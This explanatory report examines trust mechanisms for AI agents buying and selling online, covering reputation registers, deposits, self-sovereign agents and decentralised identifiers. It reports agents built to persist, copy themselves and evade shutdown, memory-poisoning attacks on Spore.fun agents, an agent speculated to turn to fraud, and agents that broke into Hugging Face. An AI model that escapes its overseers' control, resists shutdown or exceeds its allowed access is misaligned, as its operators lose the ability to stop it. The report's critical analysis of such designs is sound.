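The study sets four conditions that an average score must meet before a buyer can rely on it, and ERC-8004's averages met none of them.

Ratings are comparable only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. The register accepts almost any number, and developers choose their own labels. One satisfied customer might give the data-set seller 5 out of 5 and another 100 out of 100, for an average of 52.5. Some entries on Base are revenue figures rather than opinions, with a median of about 1,660. The researchers also found scores out of 5 mixed with scores out of 100 under the single label "review".

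A single reviewer shouldn't be able to move the score at will. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can produce any average t by adding one rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero, and the register would accept it. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average from m to t by adding n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect ratings, rounded up, where n is the number of ratings the agent already has. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90.

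Ratings also have to come from real dealings. On each of the networks, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no proof of payment and no reference to a task. The researchers also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but this seems unlikely to explain most of them.

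For ratings to be trustworthy, faking a score has to cost more than it brings in. The median cost of posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. At those prices, 1,000 false ratings would cost about $55 on Ethereum, $4.20 on BNB Smart Chain and $2.70 on Base.

The medians cover only the blockchain's fee for posting a rating. An attacker who wanted a separate wallet for each rating would also have to pay for 1,000 transfers to fund them, which might double the bill. But the register allows repeated ratings from one wallet, which would avoid that expense, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Fees vary, so 1,000 times the median is an estimate, but the actual total would have to be at least ten times the estimate before false ratings on Base cost as much as the data set.

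The typical agent on Base with traceable income had received only 70 cents, so there was not yet much to steal. That amount is still 259 times the cost of a false rating. The study doesn't measure whether anyone lost money by believing a score.

### What defenders reply

De Rossi and colleagues warned in their draft that false identities can inflate an agent's reputation. They described the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and expected other developers to build services that judge the reviewers.

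In the public discussion of the proposal, De Rossi and colleagues argued that nobody would rely on a single rating and that people would filter or weight ratings by reviewer. The register already supports this, because a buyer who requests an average has to name the reviewers to include. If the firm's agent names five companies that the firm knows, 1,000 false ratings from other wallets don't affect the average it receives.

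This works for a buyer who knows five suitable reviewers. But the registers are meant to help strangers, and a buyer without such contacts needs somebody else to pick the reviewers. The study found that services for judging reviewers didn't exist yet. Some projects have made a start, such as Helixa, which ignores the register's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base.

Other participants in the discussion didn't want a single official score anyway. One warned that it would encourage monopolies. Another argued that trust is a relation between two parties in a particular context, so two buyers may reasonably disagree about the same seller.

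A better argument for defenders is that the study's researchers could count the suspicious reviewers because every rating, payment and wallet was public. On a private marketplace, only the owner could do this, and might not publish the result. However, the owner could delete the false ratings.

### Proposed repairs

The researchers propose changes to the next version of ERC-8004:

- Search tools would hide agents whose registration files don't load or don't follow the standard.
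- Each label would have a fixed scale, and the register would reject values outside it.
- The register would use the median or leave out extreme values, and would limit how much each reviewer counts.
- Each rating would have to refer to a payment or a completed task that others can verify.
- Influence would cost more as the sums at stake rise, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.
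- The register would group reviewers by funder or by proven identity and cap the influence of each group.

The fixed scales and the median would be fairly easy to introduce and would stop the crudest attacks. The cap on each funder would be harder to get right, because it could silence thousands of honest reviewers who use the same exchange. The researchers haven't built or tested any of these changes.

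Another proposal, *AgentValve* (2026), uses no common score. It warns that a buyer who turns a public score directly into a payment decision may risk any amount, because the score doesn't limit the loss. In its design, agents limit how much they will risk on the parties they trust, and those limits also apply to everyone further along the chain. If the firm will risk 50 euros on a reseller, and the reseller invents 500 sellers that all vouch for each other, the firm still can't lose more than 50 euros to the whole group.

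### Customers who pay themselves

De Rossi and colleagues considered requiring proof of payment for every rating. They decided against it because they didn't want to tie the standard to one payment method, and because some services are free or bill customers outside the blockchain. They still encourage reviewers to attach proof.

A strict requirement would stop people from rating sellers they had never paid, but a seller could still buy from itself. The data-set seller could open a second wallet, move 40 euros into it, buy its own file and leave a perfect rating. The payment would be real, but the money would return to the first wallet, and the seller could use it for the next purchase.

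In the study, flagged reviewers had written 713 of the 770 ratings on Base that came with proof of payment. That is 92.6%, the same share as among ratings without proof. This comparison is weak by itself, because reviewers could put anything in the proof field. But 669 of the 770 ratings cited payments that the researchers could find on the blockchain. Unflagged reviewers wrote only 57 of the 770, so flagged reviewers must have written at least 612 of the 669.

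Nearly all the payments went through the Agent Commerce Protocol. If the platform funded its customers' first wallets, the researchers' rule would have flagged real customers. Either way, buyers couldn't tell which ratings to believe from proof of payment alone.

Payment volume is also easy to inflate. Shen, Zhang and colleagues examined 432,913 payments through one x402 program on Base in *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025), a survey since updated with data to 1 September 2026. The payments came to only $130,171, most of which moved on a single day in December 2025. That day, somebody sent $9,997 to a wallet, which passed half to a second wallet, which passed on half of what it received. At least 42% of the day's total came from counting the same dollars more than once. Weighting ratings by payment volume, as in the suggested repairs, would reward this kind of recirculation.

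An unavoidable fee would deter false purchases more than the payment itself. If an escrow service kept 5% of each sale, a false 40-euro purchase would cost the seller 2 euros, and 1,000 of them would cost 2,000 euros. However, honest sellers would pay the same fee, and the service would be the kind of intermediary that open registers were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why a new seller has to charge less

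Honest ratings would still favour sellers who already have them. The data set is worth 60 euros to the firm, so it should pay less than 60 euros times the chance of proper delivery. One simple rule, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, estimates this chance as

(good sales + 1)/(all sales + 2).

A seller with nine hundred good sales and no bad ones has an estimate of 901/902 and could charge almost 60 euros. A new seller has an estimate of 1/2 and has to charge less than 30 euros for the same file. After two good sales the estimate rises to 3/4, which allows a price of up to 45 euros, but some buyer first has to risk buying from a seller with no record. If buyers choose the seller with the most ratings, the new one may never get its first sale.

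This is partly justified, because a long honest record is evidence, and a seller who has one has more to lose by cheating. But several of the repairs would make entry harder. Giving more weight to agents with many verified reviewers helps those who have had time to collect them, and under *AgentValve* a newcomer whom nobody trusts yet can't sell anything on this kind of credit. A draft Ethereum standard suggests a web of trust, in which agents rely on the judgement of agents they already trust. This would help a newcomer with at least one respected contact.

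Even established agents often have to rebuild their reputation on a new network, although supporters promise one they can take anywhere. The study found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two networks were essentially unrelated. Most rated agents have little reputation to transfer. ASPERN counts about 93,000 of them, of which 75,042 have ratings from just one reviewer.

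### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit could replace the track record that a new seller lacks. If the deposit guaranteed the buyer 30 euros back after a bad delivery, a new seller with an estimated 1/2 chance of delivering well could charge the full 40 euros.

Whether the deposit also deters cheating depends on its size and on how often cheats lose it. Suppose the seller gains G by sending a worthless file, and loses a deposit D with probability q. Cheating stops paying on average when

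q × D > G.

If a seller gains 40 euros by cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught, the deposit has to be more than 200 euros, five times the price of the file. If a seller who is caught also has to return the 40 euros, the expected gain falls to 32 euros and a deposit of just over 160 euros is enough.

"Detection" here means that the firm notices the numbers are invented and complains in time, and that somebody accepts the complaint and is able to take the money. If the chance of all this rose to 80%, a deposit of just over 50 euros would be enough, so better checking may be cheaper than bigger deposits.

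A seller of data can also cheat many buyers at once, because copies cost nothing. Suppose ten worthless files would bring in 400 euros. If a single inspection with a 20% chance of success decides all ten cases, the deposit has to exceed 2,000 euros to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If each buyer independently has a 20% chance of proving the fraud, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so a deposit of roughly 450 euros is enough. This assumes that the seller loses the entire deposit after one proven complaint. If each proven complaint takes only a tenth of it, the deposit again has to exceed 2,000 euros.

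Deposits are also costly for honest sellers, who have to tie up 200 euros for as long as buyers may complain. If a judge wrongly sides with the buyer in one sale out of 50, the seller loses an average of 4 euros per sale, a tenth of the price. Many small sellers, whom open registers were supposed to help, couldn't afford this. Buyers might also invent complaints if they receive the forfeited deposit.

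In ERC-8004, De Rossi and colleagues leave it to separate systems to hold deposits and decide who loses them. Those systems could publish their verdicts in the validation register. A validator using the register might deposit its own money and lose it if its verdict proved wrong.

### What has changed since May 2026

The registers have grown quickly. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September. BNB Smart Chain had 324,450 of these, more than three times as many as in May. Most wallets there had registered only one agent, which Shen and colleagues consider consistent with people opening many wallets hoping to receive free tokens. In October, ASPERN reported 941,317 registrations, of which 22% had a readable registration file.

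It is less clear whether the ratings have improved. Ten addresses had written 42% of the 735,701 ratings that ASPERN counted. Some of these addresses may belong to monitoring services that rate agents automatically and honestly, but an average that depends so much on ten reviewers doesn't show what a wide range of reviewers think. ASPERN may cover different networks from the May study, so the figures don't show a trend.

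*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study of the early data, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which found many registrations but little sign of working agents outside a small group. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David looked at Ethereum up to 9 June and found that, after some adjustments, more active agents tended to have better reputations. The ratings might contain some information, or busy agents might be better at collecting them.

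Ethereum developers added two more draft standards for agents in October, but neither would fix the problems with the ratings. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports that one covers group decisions and the other covers how agents point to skills, tasks and identities on a blockchain.

The validation register has made the least progress. In April, according to QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), it ran only on test networks while developers finished the procedure for checking reports from secure enclaves. When the official project added the 0G blockchain on 11 June, 0G Labs (2026) announced identity and reputation registers but no validation register. In September, Shen and colleagues still found activity only in the identity and reputation registers. A buyer could look up the data-set seller and read its ratings, but the validation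 register, which might have held an independent check of the file, was not yet in use.

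## The case for agents that alone control their keys and money

Even if an independent validator had checked the data set, the selling agent's owner could still empty the agent's wallet or change its program the next day. Banks, portable credentials and public registers all leave a person in control of an agent's keys. Some developers, mostly in blockchain, want the agent alone to hold them. The agent would create its keys inside a secure enclave, as TEE_HEE did, so no person could sign in its place or spend its money.

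Supporters call an agent self-sovereign if it alone controls its keys and money. Self-sovereign identity, by contrast, leaves a firm in charge of its agent. A firm couldn't use a self-sovereign agent's keys even if it had paid for the agent. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) calls an agent sovereign only if no higher power can override its decisions.

### What supporters hope to gain

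Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. The main motive they found was distrust of the people who would otherwise be in charge.

The most common worry is that an owner will steal the money an agent holds. Suppose 50 customers each pay the data-set seller 40 euros in advance for files it will deliver over the coming year. The wallet then holds 2,000 euros, and an owner with the key could take all of it. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people trust these agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Another thought the only solution to back doors was an enclave with cryptographic proof of each decision.

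Supporters also want agents that can bind themselves to published rules. A selling agent could promise a refund to anyone who finds an error within 14 days, and its owner couldn't break the promise even if refunds became expensive. The creator of a blockchain social app made a similar point about groups that vote on how to spend a common fund: "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy."

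An agent that nobody controls might also serve rivals. Hu and colleagues mention moderators for online organisations and computer-run game characters that favor no player. Two competing firms might submit secret bids for exclusive rights to a data set. The agent could compare the bids and announce only the winner, and no person could read the bids or instruct the agent.

TEE_HEE's builders also had a less practical motive. In the text that Nous Research published, they liken an agent whose developers can intervene to a tightrope walker wearing safety ropes, and say they want to see an agent act without that protection. They also call the agent's accounts its "property", which they define as what it can defend by itself.

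Many developers simply want to make money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes a principal who keeps an owner's key, sets the agent's goal and collects the surplus. Hu and Fangting call this agent sovereign because nobody can extract the keys sealed in its enclave, and reserve "self-sovereign" for an agent that is its own principal. A customer told that an agent is sovereign should ask whether somebody still has an owner's key.

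The interviewees build these systems, research them or invest in them. Their answers show why developers like exclusive control, but not whether a firm with 40 euros to spend would care about it.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun put several of these ideas into practice with real money. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala, the company whose software had run TEE_HEE, launched it on 25 December 2024.

Each Spore.fun agent was a language-model program running in one of Phala's enclaves. It controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X, and it stored what people wrote to it in a memory that influenced its later posts. It paid the rent for its enclave with the proceeds from a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, rather than by selling a product. The agent issued the coin itself and promoted it on X.

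An agent could reproduce once its coin reached a total nominal value of $500,000. The program copied the parent's settings, changed some of them at random, and started child agents with their own wallets and coins. An agent that did not reach this value within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down. People had some influence over the children because holders of the parent's coin voted on their traits, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

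Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment from January to April 2025 in *Spore in the Wild*. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the coins on the blockchain and interviewed the developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. If it could spend that sum at face value, it could pay costs of $30 a day for more than ten years.

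The descendants struggled at first because traders known as snipers watched the wallets that funded new coins and bought most of the initial supply as soon as a coin appeared. The developers first had the agents try seven launches at once and keep the one that snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained. They then had the agents test launches at random and announce a coin only after the early trading looked natural.

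Other people attacked the agents' memory, repeating an insult so often that an agent began to use it. One developer told Hu and colleagues that attackers had also posted about a coin until an agent treated it as its own. The enclave kept the keys secret, but it couldn't protect agents from false information about what they owned. The same trick might get an agent to spend its customers' money.

Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, had identical code. When a developer suggested letting the community help design their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted no such features, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' different memories and the randomness of language models, rather than to any real intention. Someone auditing the code could not have predicted which agent would refuse.

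People intervened quite often in Spore.fun, which Phala advertises as evolution without human intervention. The developers rewrote the launch procedure between generations. Their kill switch stopped an agent if its coin fell for two weeks, and Hu and Rong report that the developers could also use it on any agent at will. X could suspend the agents' accounts and required a verified phone number from anyone using its developer tools. Even if the agents had sole use of their keys, they didn't decide whether they kept running.

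Exclusive control probably didn't bring in the money either, since speculators evidently didn't insist on proof that no person was involved. Truth Terminal, whose operators could have used its accounts themselves, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its fans launched a meme coin that reached a nominal value of $1 billion.

### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent by its ability to keep itself running. It obtains and spends its own resources, and plans and acts online without needing people to take part. They analyse the prospect of such agents to prepare for the risks, and say they don't advocate building them.

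Their definition has four properties. The agent works without supervision (operational independence) and earns enough to do without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down (persistence). It can also change its methods when conditions change (adaptive capability). An agent acquires these properties over four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
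|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computers that a sponsor pays for | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and cover its own costs | Its host shuts down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines and transfer its keys and memory to them | Others shut down copies faster than it can start new ones |
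| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise, test and replace its own strategies and code | No single company or authority can do it alone |

TEE_HEE had exclusive control of its keys for a week, but it ran on a machine that its builders could unplug. Qu and colleagues describe agents that cover their own costs without exclusive control, using a wallet they share with their developer, who could withdraw the money. In another arrangement, each agent has a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect both arrangements to appear before agents with fully independent wallets, because developers will want a share of the income.

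The original Spore.fun agent reached the second level at most. Its children were separate agents with their own coins, not spare copies that could take over its work, and they all depended on Phala's cloud. Qu and colleagues add that such agents are fragile because they usually have only one source of income.

An agent can have its own private key without being independent. The agent in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* ran for 2.36 days on a test blockchain, using a neural network whose 416 weights were all derived from its private key, but the operator of its computer could still have halted or seized it.

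### Covering the costs

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], is at least as high as its costs:

E[R] ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transactions + retries.

Suppose the data-set seller has to support itself. It spends 30 euros a day: 14 on inference (running the language model), 5 on tools and source data, 4 on hosting, 1 on transaction fees and 6 on retries after failed attempts. If it has a 75% chance of selling one 40-euro file each day, its expected daily revenue is 0.75 × 40 = 30 euros, so it just breaks even.

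Breaking even on average isn't enough to survive, though. The seller gains 10 euros on a day with a sale and loses 30 on a day without one. If it starts with 90 euros, three days in a row without a sale would use up its reserve, and the chance of that in any given three days is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. If the odds never improve, it is certain to run out of money eventually, so it needs a regular surplus or someone willing to rescue it.

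A new seller is even worse off because, without a track record, it might have to charge less than 30 euros for the same file. Even a sale every day then wouldn't cover its costs. Small payments would hardly help, since the seller would need about 750 a day at four cents each, roughly the average for x402 in its busiest week.

Qu and colleagues cite one agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. An agent running that model all week would spend about $168 and, with the same income, have about $32 left for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, so they don't show that an agent can run a viable business, but they suggest that costs and income can already be close in a narrow trade.

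### What agents could earn from freelance work

As a broader measure, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the work as at least equal to a professional's. Qu and colleagues quote a success rate of 2.5%, which is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and the older, cheaper Opus 4.8 on 8.3%.

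These rates allow a rough estimate of income. According to Scale Labs, which developed the index with the center, the 240 projects had an average value of $632.60 and a median of $200. If success doesn't depend on the price, Fable 5 would earn

0.158 × $632.60 ≈ $100

per project attempted. The test allowed it to spend up to $150 per project. At that limit it would lose about $50 each time, and would need a success rate of about 24% to break even. Opus 4.8 would earn about $53 against a limit of $50, so the weaker model might be the better business.

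Actual costs were probably lower, since the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects wouldn't reach them. An agent could also specialise in work it does well. But half the projects were worth $200 or less, and at $200 Fable 5 would earn only about $32 per attempt. The estimate also assumes that the agent wins every commission it seeks and that clients don't pay less for AI work.

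An agent without a person in charge would also have to judge its own work before sending it to a client, which is a serious weakness at present. The center built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%. An agent that sent out everything the automated judge approved would soon have many dissatisfied clients.

Newer models still fall short on office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI systems on tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI. The best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A client might pay nothing for a report that is only two-thirds complete. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

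The evidence suggests that an agent could probably support itself now in some narrow line of work, especially if it used a cheap model and its developer had chosen the work carefully. The third level is harder to assess. According to Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 didn't copy their own weights or try to obtain other computers. Since they didn't try to escape, the incident doesn't show whether they could have.

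A self-supporting agent also has to choose its model. It may earn more with a commercial model, but the provider can close the agent's account. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the agent could move between hosts but would have to pay for the hardware itself.

Hyperdimensional expects self-sovereign agents soon, but thinks competition will push pay for online odd jobs down to what agents need to keep running, and crime may then pay better. Qu and colleagues share this concern, noting that an agent built for a harmless purpose could turn to fraud if it found fraud more profitable. An agent that has to earn the money for its next day of hosting is therefore not obviously safer for a customer than one with an owner.

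### Which benefits need exclusive control

Customers who fear theft have simpler remedies. The seller's 2,000 euros of advance payments could go into escrow, which would release 40 euros for each delivery and refund the rest at the end of the year. The owner could then keep all of the agent's keys but couldn't take the money early. If a person needs to judge the deliveries, an ordinary trustee could hold the money.

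Shared keys are another option. Suppose the wallet needs signatures from any two of three people: the owner, an accountant and a customer. If each has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are dishonest is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%,

compared with 5% for the owner alone. The improvement would be smaller if the three were friends. But honest keyholders could also refuse a payment that somebody had tricked the agent into proposing, which they couldn't do if the agent alone held the key. Some of the developers in *Trustless Autonomy* already favor such arrangements, including a group that can freeze an agent or approve its updates.

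Even when an agent alone controls its keys and money, a developer who bought its coin early can still dump it from a private wallet. The developer quoted by Hu and colleagues had this fear in mind. Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, considered a more conventional solution for its fortune, a charitable trust with a board of trustees to hold the assets and guide the AI.

Exclusive control is more useful when an agent has to apply published rules that require judgement. A simple program can refund every customer who complains within 14 days, but it can't decide whether a complaint about invented numbers is justified. A language model can try to, but customers would want to know that the owner hadn't secretly told it to reject expensive complaints.

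Publishing the model, the instructions and the evidence would let outsiders repeat the decision, if the model gives the same answer each time. DeepGov, a project for distributing public funds, already promises that people can rerun its AI's predictions. Outsiders would usually discover cheating only after the money had moved, but a two-day delay before each payment would give them time to object. Giving the agent exclusive control would prevent the owner from interfering in the first place, though it wouldn't improve the model's judgement. This protection would be more useful where decisions are urgent or the evidence is too private to publish.

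The secret auction is the strongest case for such agents. Publishing the code doesn't stop an operator from reading the bids, and people who share the keys could leak the bids. A notary could run the auction, but might charge more than the data is worth, and a bidder might know the notary. A program in an enclave could receive both bids, sign the result and delete everything else. It would need exclusive access to the bids for perhaps an hour, but it wouldn't need its own money, a way to copy itself or protection against being switched off. The bidders would still have to trust the company that made the chip and whoever checked the program.

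## Whether decentralised identity removes the need for trusted authorities

Critics of decentralised identity say it only moves the central party somewhere else, much as the secret auction replaces trust in a notary with trust in a chip manufacturer.

When W3C (2022) adopted decentralised identifiers as a web standard, it said they don't require a centralised registry and give people and organisations more control over their information. In The Daily Swig's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities*, Stephen Wilson, managing director of Lockstep Group, objects that the parties he deals with want proof of his age, driving licence or qualifications. Those credentials are still "administered by external authorities", whoever owns the identifier.

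W3C and Wilson can both be right, because W3C was describing identifiers and Wilson was describing credentials. The firm's agent can create a DID without anyone's permission. But on the first purchase, the seller wants to know that a real company will pay, and someone other than the buyer has to confirm this.

### What the data-set purchase still depends on

A root of trust is a party or component that one has to trust because nothing further vouches for it. In the credential protocol by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, the shared ledger is the technical root and the issuer is the organisational one. The 40-euro purchase has roots of trust under all four views:

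| What somebody has to trust | Banks and platforms | Credentials that agents carry | Public registers | Agents with sole control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The bank that vouches for its customer | A company register, a bank or earlier customers | Reviewers and validators | Whoever audited the agent's code |
| List of accepted issuers | The card network's register | The seller's own list, or one it adopts | The buyer's choice of reviewers | The buyer's choice of auditors |
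| Ledger operators | None | Only if the DIDs are on a ledger | Yes | Only if the agent's money is on a blockchain |
| Wallet software | The bank's app | The agent's credential wallet | The agent's blockchain wallet | The program in the enclave |
| Hardware maker | The maker of the employee's phone | The maker of the machine that stores the key | The maker of the machine that stores the key | The chip manufacturer, which signs the main evidence |
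| Card network or other payment company | The card network | The card network, if the agent pays by card | The issuer of the dollar token | The issuer of the dollar token, if the agent uses one |

Under decentralised identity, several parties can still do different kinds of damage. A careless company register can confirm a company that doesn't exist. A ledger's operators can't forge the register's signature, but they could refuse to record that its key has changed. Faulty wallet software can leak a private key, and a card network can turn a buyer away.

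Deciding which issuers to accept is the hardest problem when agents carry their own credentials. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues say they have not resolved how to identify trustworthy issuers, who designates them, or under what law others may rely on them. They built both organisations in their prototype, so they could tell each agent which issuer to accept. Two real firms with no prior contact would need another way to decide.

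The prototype's design assumes that participants from several organisations govern the ledger jointly, but in the test neither organisation helped run it. That is reasonable for a test, but it provides little evidence of whether competing firms would agree to share the work.

### From a key to a company

A ledger can prove that a certain key signed a transaction at a certain time, but not who held the key. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) give the example of a key that supposedly belongs to the finance chief of a Delaware company. Nothing on the ledger connects the key to the person, the company or a court that could hear a complaint.

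McCormack and Fisher propose combining four kinds of evidence: who the person is, which organisation they act for, what the two sides agreed and under which law, and what the agent may do. McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association and Fisher heads the blockchain company Integra Ledger. Their plan uses both arbitrators and blockchains, so both organisations could benefit from it, but their description of the gap is accurate.

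The link between a person and an organisation breaks most often, according to Fisher and McCormack. Every chain of company filings ends with somebody signing a statement that they may act for the company. Criminals exploit this by posing as executives or suppliers in emails, causing more than $2.9 billion in reported losses a year in the United States. Signing orders with a known key would protect the small firm from an impostor with a similar email address, but might not protect it from an employee who registered a key in its name without permission.

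An easier way to link a key to a company is to publish the key in the company's internet domain records. The seller can look it up there and infer that whoever controls the website also controls the agent. Fisher and McCormack consider this weaker than a signed attestation but far more practical for routine dealings. This method would probably be enough for a 40-euro sale, though the seller would be relying on the domain-name system.

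They also argue that the payment method decides how accountable an agent is, which overstates its effect. They say an agent that pays through the payment company Stripe benefits from existing identity checks, while a pure cryptocurrency wallet leaves "no person, no entity, no jurisdiction, and no recourse". But the wallet's owner can present a credential from a company register, and an escrow service can refund a buyer who never learns the seller's name. The firm has to arrange the credential and the escrow separately, whereas its bank has already checked who owns its account.

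The EU's eIDAS regulation sets three grades of electronic signature. A typed name can count as a simple signature. An advanced signature must be uniquely linked to the signer and under their sole control. A qualified signature must also be backed by a regulated provider, and it carries the same legal weight as a handwritten one. A signature alone can't prove sole control, so the strongest grade still depends on an authority.

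### The objections to the W3C standard

People have been trying to use decentralised identity for about ten years, and a dispute at W3C shows how hard it is to agree even on the identifiers. A decentralised identifier (DID) consists of the prefix "did:", the name of a method, and a string of characters. The method is a set of rules for creating the identifier and finding its public keys. With did:key, the string encodes the public key. With did:web, the keys are on a website, and many other methods each use a particular blockchain. W3C's working group standardised the common format but not the methods, which its charter had excluded.

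In 2021, Google, Apple and Mozilla formally objected to the proposed standard for decentralised identifiers (DIDs). *14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec* (Reed and Sabadello) reproduces the objections with notes from a discussion of them. Google argued that nobody could judge the standard without the methods, and wanted at least three methods ready first. It noted that one existing method, did:ccp, relied on a single server. Apple wanted at least one method that worked out of the box. Mozilla argued that developers had more incentive to invent a method than to support someone else's, and that the standard shouldn't be called decentralised if it allowed centralised methods. The companies also opposed methods that use proof of work, the energy-intensive procedure behind Bitcoin.

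Members of the working group replied that they had done what their charter asked. More than 100 methods already produced records in the same format, so software could read records from any of them. One participant expected the market to deal with the large number of methods. Others complained that the objectors had not contributed during the work. That was only partly fair to Mozilla, which, according to a comment in W3C's *Report for the DiD Formal Objections*, had informally objected to the charter in 2019.

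Markus Sabadello, an editor of the standard, told The Daily Swig that some supporters suspected large companies of protecting businesses built on central control. Microsoft planned to use the standard and supported its publication, but asked for one method that everybody would have to implement.

W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022) records that the director overruled the three objections on 30 June 2022. The director also said that the group should next deliver standard methods and show that different implementations work together. Andrieu (2023), in *[wbs] response to 'Call for Review* objected to that plan from the opposite side. He had edited related W3C documents for years, and thought that letting the group standardise unnamed methods would undermine decentralisation.

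W3C welcomed work on standard methods as long as it happened outside the working group (*Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter*, 2024). The group feared that picking methods itself would lead people to think some were better than others (W3C, *DID Methods Working Group (#492) marked as Horizontal review requested*). A proposed second group would standardise several methods, including one with no single point of failure. Sporny (2026), another editor of the standard, wrote in February that the proposal still needed a W3C member to volunteer as co-chair.

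The market hasn't reduced the number of methods. W3C (2026) listed about 230 in June, including did:ccp. The *2025-09-16 Meeting Notes* of the identity group Trust over IP (ToIP, 2025) say that the market "did not decide". The Decentralized Identity Foundation has therefore begun to review methods and recommend some, starting with did:webvh, which uses ordinary websites.

Mozilla was right that methods would multiply. The complaint about electricity is weaker now, at least for Ethereum, which stopped using proof of work in September 2022.

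A seller's software must be able to look up keys under every method it accepts. It can use a resolver, a program that handles many methods. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues gave each of their organisations its own copy of one. If a small seller rents this service instead, the company that runs it could return a false key. A seller could accept only three or four common methods, but it would then turn away agents that use others. A standard for lookups reached its testing stage in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026). It still needs two independent implementations of every feature, and it won't determine which methods a seller should accept.

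Some current methods aren't very decentralised. In a reply to the objectors, Sporny wrote that did:web lets large institutions adopt DIDs without committing to a "truly decentralized" method. W3C's list gives a single web directory as the registry for the method used by the social network Bluesky. South Korea's interior ministry has a method for the national mobile identity system, and Mastercard has one for its own ID service. The list doesn't include user numbers for each method, but organisations evidently find the common format useful even if they keep a central registry.

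### What happened to Sovrin

Sovrin tried to provide a shared public ledger specifically for identity. Organisations called stewards ran the computers that maintained the ledger. Hack Liberty's *The Sovrin Foundation* dates the foundation to September 2016 and records an outage of the main network from 8 to 11 December 2018.

In February 2025, the Sovrin Foundation (2025) announced that its network would probably close. No new organisation had signed up in 2024 to submit entries to the ledger. The foundation also blamed unclear regulation, technical problems and stewards who took little part in governance. Its trustees faced a $2 million debt left by the previous board. Utah dissolved the foundation on 21 May 2025 at the board's request. According to the Sovrin Foundation (2026), the ledger remains online as a read-only archive, with the identity company Trinsic as its volunteer caretaker.

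If the data-set seller had registered its DID on Sovrin, a buyer could still look up the old public key. But the seller couldn't record a new one, whether to replace a stolen key or to switch to post-quantum signatures. It would have to create another identifier elsewhere and ask every issuer for new credentials. A rival network, cheqd, offered money and technical help to projects that wanted to move. Sovrin's users could therefore replace it, but moving took work, and they first needed to know that it was closing.

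The forum thread *Sovrin Announces MainNet's 'Likely Shutdown'* quotes an explanation from Trinsic's Riley Hughes, a former Sovrin Foundation employee: "Without an incentive to keep operating nodes, eventually the network would break down." This is a serious risk for any new ledger used only for agents' identities. The risk is smaller for Ethereum, whose operators earn fees from many kinds of transactions and would keep running it even if nobody registered another agent.

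Fisher and McCormack think earlier attempts to give people their own signing keys failed because the technology was too complicated for everyday use. Agents may avoid this problem, since ordinary software can manage keys. But shops still need a reason to accept unfamiliar credentials, and firms have little reason to obtain credentials that shops don't accept. Wilson complained in 2022 that nobody had accounted for what it would cost existing businesses to integrate DIDs, and replacing the customer with an agent doesn't remove that cost.

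### Lists and credentials backed by governments

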